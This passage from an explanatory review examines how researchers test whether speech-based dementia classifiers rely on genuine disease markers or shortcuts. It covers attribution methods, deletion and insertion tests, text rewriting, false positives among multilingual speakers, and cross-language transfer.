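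This share ranged from 0.10 to 0.99 for Integrated Gradients, depending on the texts, the type of shortcut and settings such as the baseline. A simpler method, which measures only the size of the gradient at the actual text, scored between 0.87 and 1.00. However, it doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the output, and it did much worse on an older type of network.

Bastings and colleagues knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) addresses the harder case, in which a researcher doesn't yet suspect a particular shortcut, and concludes that such explanations may fail to reveal it.

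### Removing and restoring words

A deletion test checks an attribution by masking the words with the most credit. If P is the predicted probability of dementia, the effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{del}} = P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{masked}}$$

This should be positive if the words raised the prediction. An insertion test starts from a masked text, restores the credited words and measures how much P rises.

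Sundararajan and colleagues warn that such tests can mislead, since the output may change only because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. A transcript full of gaps is one such input, but a swap test leaves ordinary sentences.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a preliminary check that doesn't require editing any texts. It uses cases where a suspected word points to the wrong label. In the invented dataset of 400 people, "husband" was more common among healthy women, so the useful cases are the 30 ill women who mention a husband. If a model labels a larger share of them healthy than of the 70 ill women who don't mention one, it may be relying on the word. The two groups could differ in other ways, so the next step is to confirm the finding with edited texts.

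### A classifier that fills in a blank

In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) applied probes, attributions and both perturbation tests to dementia classifiers built from BERT. Their prompted model receives a transcript followed by "Patient has diagnosis" and a blank, and predicts the missing word. "Healthy" counts as a healthy result, and "dementia", "Alzheimer's", "disfluent" and "disordered" count as dementia. For comparison, they trained a plain classifier on the transcripts alone, and another that receives the same prompt but outputs a diagnosis directly instead of filling in the blank.

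Each model was trained on 105 Carolina transcripts and the 108 ADReSS training transcripts, then tested on the 48 ADReSS test speakers. This was repeated five times from different random starting points. No model was clearly best. The prompted model was 83% accurate and the other two 81%, a difference of one person, while the plain classifier had the highest area under the ROC curve (0.89, compared with 0.88 for the prompted model).

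A probe predicted the diagnosis from the prompted model's internal state at the blank with a macro F1 of 0.80. It scored 0.47 when the diagnoses were shuffled, so the 0.80 doesn't come from the probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels. But a high score is unsurprising, because the model computes its answer from that state. The probe also can't show what separated the patients from the controls, since a model that relied entirely on transcript length could produce the same result.

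The classifier that receives the prompt without filling in the blank doesn't use its final state at the blank to produce its output. Yet a probe of that state scored 0.77, the same as a probe of the state the classifier does use.

The words credited most with raising the prompted model's prediction were "reach", "out", "something", "anything" and "cookies", with "well" a little lower. Those that lowered it most included "okay", "lid", "guess", "cabinets" and "curtains". The table compares some of these scores with SHAP results, but only the signs are comparable because the two methods use different scales.

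| Word | Uses in the 48 transcripts | Integrated Gradients, with standard deviation across runs | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach | 11 | 0.25 ± 0.19 | 0.028 |
| cookies | 30 | 0.11 ± 0.19 | −0.023 |
| well | 29 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.016 |
| guess | 9 | −0.11 ± 0.06 | −0.016 |

The methods agreed on the direction for 11 of the 20 words at the top and bottom of the list, and chance alone would give 10 on average. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between training runs rather than between the methods, because the SHAP analysis covered only one of the five runs. The score for "cookies" varied so much between runs that even its sign is uncertain. Some scores are also based on very few uses of the word. "Something" ranks third but occurs only five times in the test transcripts, and it met the paper's minimum of ten only because the paper counted each use once per run.

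As with "sink" and "stool", credit for picture words doesn't by itself show that the classifier relies on a shortcut. A list of credited words also can't include the details a speaker left out, which may be the stronger evidence.

The next table gives the results of the deletion and insertion tests in percentage points. A positive number means that the words shifted the prediction in the direction their credit implied.

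| | Fall after masking the top 20% and 50% of words | Rise after restoring the top 20% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 0.6 and −3.2 | −3.5 and −9.2 |
| Plain classifier | 1.4 and 0.7 | 8.1 and 12.2 |
| Classifier with the prompt | 4.3 and 2.6 | 7.9 and 12.3 |

Restoring words that supposedly indicated dementia lowered the prompted model's confidence in predicting dementia. The other two classifiers passed this insertion test. Their deletion effects were also positive, but most were smaller than the variation between runs.

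Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suggest that the prompted model relies on interactions between the transcript and the prompt, which a score for each word can't capture. The test may also disadvantage this model, because masking usually replaces a word with the same symbol that marks the blank, and the model has learned to replace that symbol with a diagnosis.

The paper's definitions of the deletion and insertion tests also don't match its results. As defined, the two tests should give identical results, because restoring the masked words recreates the original transcript, but the reported results differ. The insertion test probably started with more of the transcript masked, which would make its inputs even less natural.

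Masking the half of the words credited with the most influence on the prediction, whether toward or away from dementia, raised the predicted probability of dementia by 18 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. The models may treat missing content as a sign of dementia, or they may just respond to the gaps themselves. Masking the same number of randomly chosen words would help distinguish these explanations.

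### When the credited words sound clinical

In *MEMOR-E*, Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake (2026) draw a much more favourable conclusion from Integrated Gradients. They built a robot dog that gives reminders to people with Alzheimer's disease, and trained classifiers on Pitt transcripts to estimate how impaired a person is. The Cookie Theft classifier, a Longformer, was 79% accurate on 552 descriptions in cross-validation. They grouped words into categories and compared each category's share of the text with its share of the attribution.

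| | Share of words, healthy and ill | Share of credit, healthy and ill |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 4.2% and 3.4% | 4.5% and 2.7% |
| Fillers such as "um" | 5.0% and 6.4% | 2.5% and 4.2% |
| Pause codes | 0.7% and 1.5% | 0.2% and 1.2% |

Content words, such as nouns and verbs, received about 70% of the credit in both groups. Smaili and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on meaningful language rather than "superficial artifacts". They add that the match between frequency and credit indicates real patterns rather than spurious correlations.

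This evidence doesn't exclude a shortcut. "Husband" is a content word, so content words would also get most of the credit in a classifier that relied heavily on it. A shortcut word is by definition more common in one group, so a classifier that used it would also show the match with frequency. The pause codes could reflect a transcriber's knowledge of the diagnoses. The team ran no deletion or insertion tests, so it is uncertain whether the credited words affected the output at all.

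The pronoun result shows how easily researchers can find a plausible explanation for either outcome. Smaili and colleagues interpret frequent pronouns as a sign of healthy, coherent speech. In ADReSS, which comes from the same corpus, Phelps and colleagues found a pronoun-to-noun ratio of 1.10 for patients and 0.60 for controls, which fits the usual view that patients substitute pronouns for nouns. The measures differ, but if frequent pronouns had counted as evidence of dementia, researchers could have called that clinically plausible too. Fillers have the same problem, since "uh" counted as evidence against dementia in Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's prompted model.

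Smaili and colleagues' other classifiers could be used to test the attribution analysis. Only patients did the recall, fluency and sentence tasks in Pitt, so the team used a language model to write transcripts for imaginary healthy people. The classifiers scored a perfect 1.000 on all three tasks, which the team attributes to differences between real and synthetic text. If the analysis also credited words that looked clinically sensible in these classifiers, it would have failed to reveal an obvious shortcut.

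### Changing the wording but keeping the meaning

Researchers can remove the original wording and see how well a classifier still performs, rather than explain its use of individual words. Phelps and colleagues did this by rewriting the ADReSS descriptions and transcripts of the Dog Story, a test in which Brazilian participants tell a story from seven pictures. The Dog Story dataset is in Portuguese and has 139 people, only 23 of them with Alzheimer's disease.

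A translation program turned the Portuguese stories into English before the rewriting. Besides the lists of scenes and summaries of three lengths, Phelps and colleagues made a more drastic version by having an image generator draw a picture from each list of scenes and another model describe the picture in words. They trained and tested a new BERT classifier on each version.

In ADReSS, the rewriting removed most of the difference in pronoun-to-noun ratio. With long summaries, for example, the ratio was 0.23 for patients and 0.21 for controls. The table gives macro F1, averaged over ten runs.

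| Version | English (ADReSS) | Portuguese (Dog Story) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| English translation | – | 0.64 |
| One-sentence summary | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Concise summary | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Long summary | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| List of scenes | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Description of the generated picture | 0.53 | 0.52 |

In English, every rewrite lowered the score by at least 0.10, but classifiers still did clearly better than guessing on all the summaries and scene lists. The score may have dropped because the original wording contained markers of disease, because it contained shortcuts, or because the language model left out relevant details.

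The Portuguese results are harder to interpret. The one-sentence summaries were nearly useless, scoring close to the macro F1 of 0.45 that labelling everyone healthy would give. The list of scenes scored higher than the original, but the improvement amounts to about three more of the 23 patients detected. Phelps and colleagues report it as statistically significant, though their test compares ten runs on the same people.

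They conclude that loss of meaning is the most fundamental effect of Alzheimer's disease on language. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the content of a description can reveal the disease even without the original wording. Rewriting should remove transcription codes and most dialect words, so it is a good test for shortcuts that depend on them, but it can't remove a proxy that is part of the content. For example, a faithful summary of "My husband died in March" will still reveal that the speaker is a widow.

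### False alarms among multilingual speakers

Testing a classifier on a different population can expose problems that don't appear in the original data. Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) did this in *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*. They used CognoMemory, an online system in which an animated agent asks 14 questions, with tasks that include recalling recent news, listing words, describing pictures and reading aloud. They trained classifiers to distinguish healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, mainly on speech from 974 people who spoke only English.

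They then tested healthy people from six groups. Four groups spoke English as well as Somali, Chinese or various languages of the South Asian communities in Bradford and Sheffield. The table shows results for the most accurate classifiers, language models trained on automatic transcripts.

| Group | People | Average age | Wrongly flagged as impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only, younger | 163 | 48 | 12% |
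| English only, older | 56 | 83 | 16% |
| Somali | 54 | 41 | 37% |
| Chinese | 47 | 56 | 28% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 54 | 31% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 52 | 35% |

Overall, the classifiers wrongly flagged 33% of multilingual speakers and 13% of people who spoke only English. The 95% interval for the difference is about 12 to 28 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Age can't explain the difference either, because the multilingual groups were much younger than the older English group. Undiagnosed dementia should be rare at the multilingual speakers' ages.

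The problem may be worse for groups absent from the training data. For each test group, Pahar and colleagues added four fifths of its members to the training data and tested on the rest. Every member of these groups was healthy, so a classifier could have learned to treat signs of a Somali background, for example, as evidence of health. The classifier still misclassified more than a third of the Somali speakers as ill.

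Errors in speech recognition are probably not the main cause of the gap. The recogniser used for the classifiers made 37 errors per 100 words for the Bradford group and 39 for healthy people who spoke only English. Classifiers that used only the sound of the voice showed no significant gap, which suggests that the gap comes from the words. It was significant mainly for the memory, word-listing and reading tasks.

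One possible reason is that the classifiers learned real markers of dementia that have another cause in these speakers. For example, someone listing words in a second language may produce fewer of them, as a person with dementia does. Another is that the classifiers learned a shortcut based on place names. When asked about the news and their schooldays, people with dementia often named places, and South Asian speakers mentioned Pakistan and Lahore. Replacing "Lahore" with "Leeds" in the transcripts would test whether the name itself affects the prediction.

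The team also trained classifiers on Pitt and tested them on CognoMemory's Cookie Theft descriptions. The classifiers correctly labeled 70% of healthy people who spoke only English and 58% of healthy multilingual speakers. Even for the English-only group, the false positive rate was 30%, which is poor for classifiers trained on the field's standard dataset.

No multilingual participant had a cognitive impairment, because the people with impairments whom the team approached didn't know enough English to complete the test. The study therefore can't show whether the classifiers would rank ill multilingual speakers above healthy ones. If they would, a different cut-off might solve much of the problem.

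### What success and failure on new data mean

Success on a new group, task or language is better evidence that a classifier uses markers of disease than a plausible list of the words it relies on. A shortcut usually depends on how one study recruited, interviewed or recorded people, so it is unlikely to predict the diagnosis elsewhere. The list is likely to look plausible whether the classifier uses markers or shortcuts, because transcripts of picture descriptions are full of picture words and fillers.

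Bayes' rule makes the comparison concrete, here with invented numbers. Suppose a classifier is equally likely to rely mainly on markers or mainly on shortcuts, and the chances of each result are as follows.

| Result | Chance if it uses markers | Chance if it uses shortcuts | Probability of markers after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible list of words | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Success on new data | 50% | 10% | 83% |
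| Failure on new data | 50% | 90% | 36% |

Success raises the probability a lot, while failure lowers it only modestly, because classifiers that use real markers often fail on new data too.

A classifier may fail on a new language because its underlying language model doesn't know that language. In *Forgotten Words*, Floresca, Hao and colleagues (2026) had translators put DementiaBank transcripts into Filipino while keeping the repetitions and false starts. A BERT classifier trained on the English versions had a macro F1 of only 0.455 on the Filipino ones, no better than guessing. The content was the same, so this failure isn't evidence that the classifier had relied on a shortcut. Training on both languages raised the scores to about 0.97. Those scores are suspiciously high, and they don't show that the classifiers use markers of dementia, because a translation can also preserve shortcuts.

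A marker can also depend on the task or language. Ikeuchi, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks*, analysed five datasets in English, Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese, in which people described pictures, read aloud, recalled life events or talked to a psychiatrist. Timing features such as pauses helped detect impairment in all five datasets. Speech rate was useful mainly when the task fixed what people had to say, and the useful measures of pitch differed between Mandarin and the other languages. A classifier that relied on speech rate could therefore work on picture descriptions but fail when people recalled life events, even though slow speech was a real marker in the first task.

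The timing result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a transfer test would give, because Ikeuchi and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each dataset. Their feature selection also kept between 86 and 142 features on average, so being selected was not a demanding standard.

*Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026) reports that balanced accuracy in detecting Parkinson's disease fell by an average of 1.9, 12.5 and 16.3 percentage points on three increasingly difficult tests, the last of which used a corpus in another language. Performance depended more on the recording task than on whether the underlying speech model was multilingual.

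A classifier can do well on new data by using a shortcut that was also present in the old data. Patients are older than controls in many dementia datasets, so a classifier that relies on signs of age could do well on several of them. The new data should therefore lack the suspected shortcut or, as in Sheng and colleagues' resampled test sets, reverse it. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's 83% result does not come from such a test, because their training data included ADReSS transcripts.

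When a classifier fails on a new group, researchers can check whether the feature still separates ill from healthy people within that group. If ill Somali speakers list fewer English words than healthy ones of similar age, education and fluency in English, the word count is still a marker and needs separate norms for that group. If they don't, the count may be useless there, but it could still be a marker in people who speak only English.
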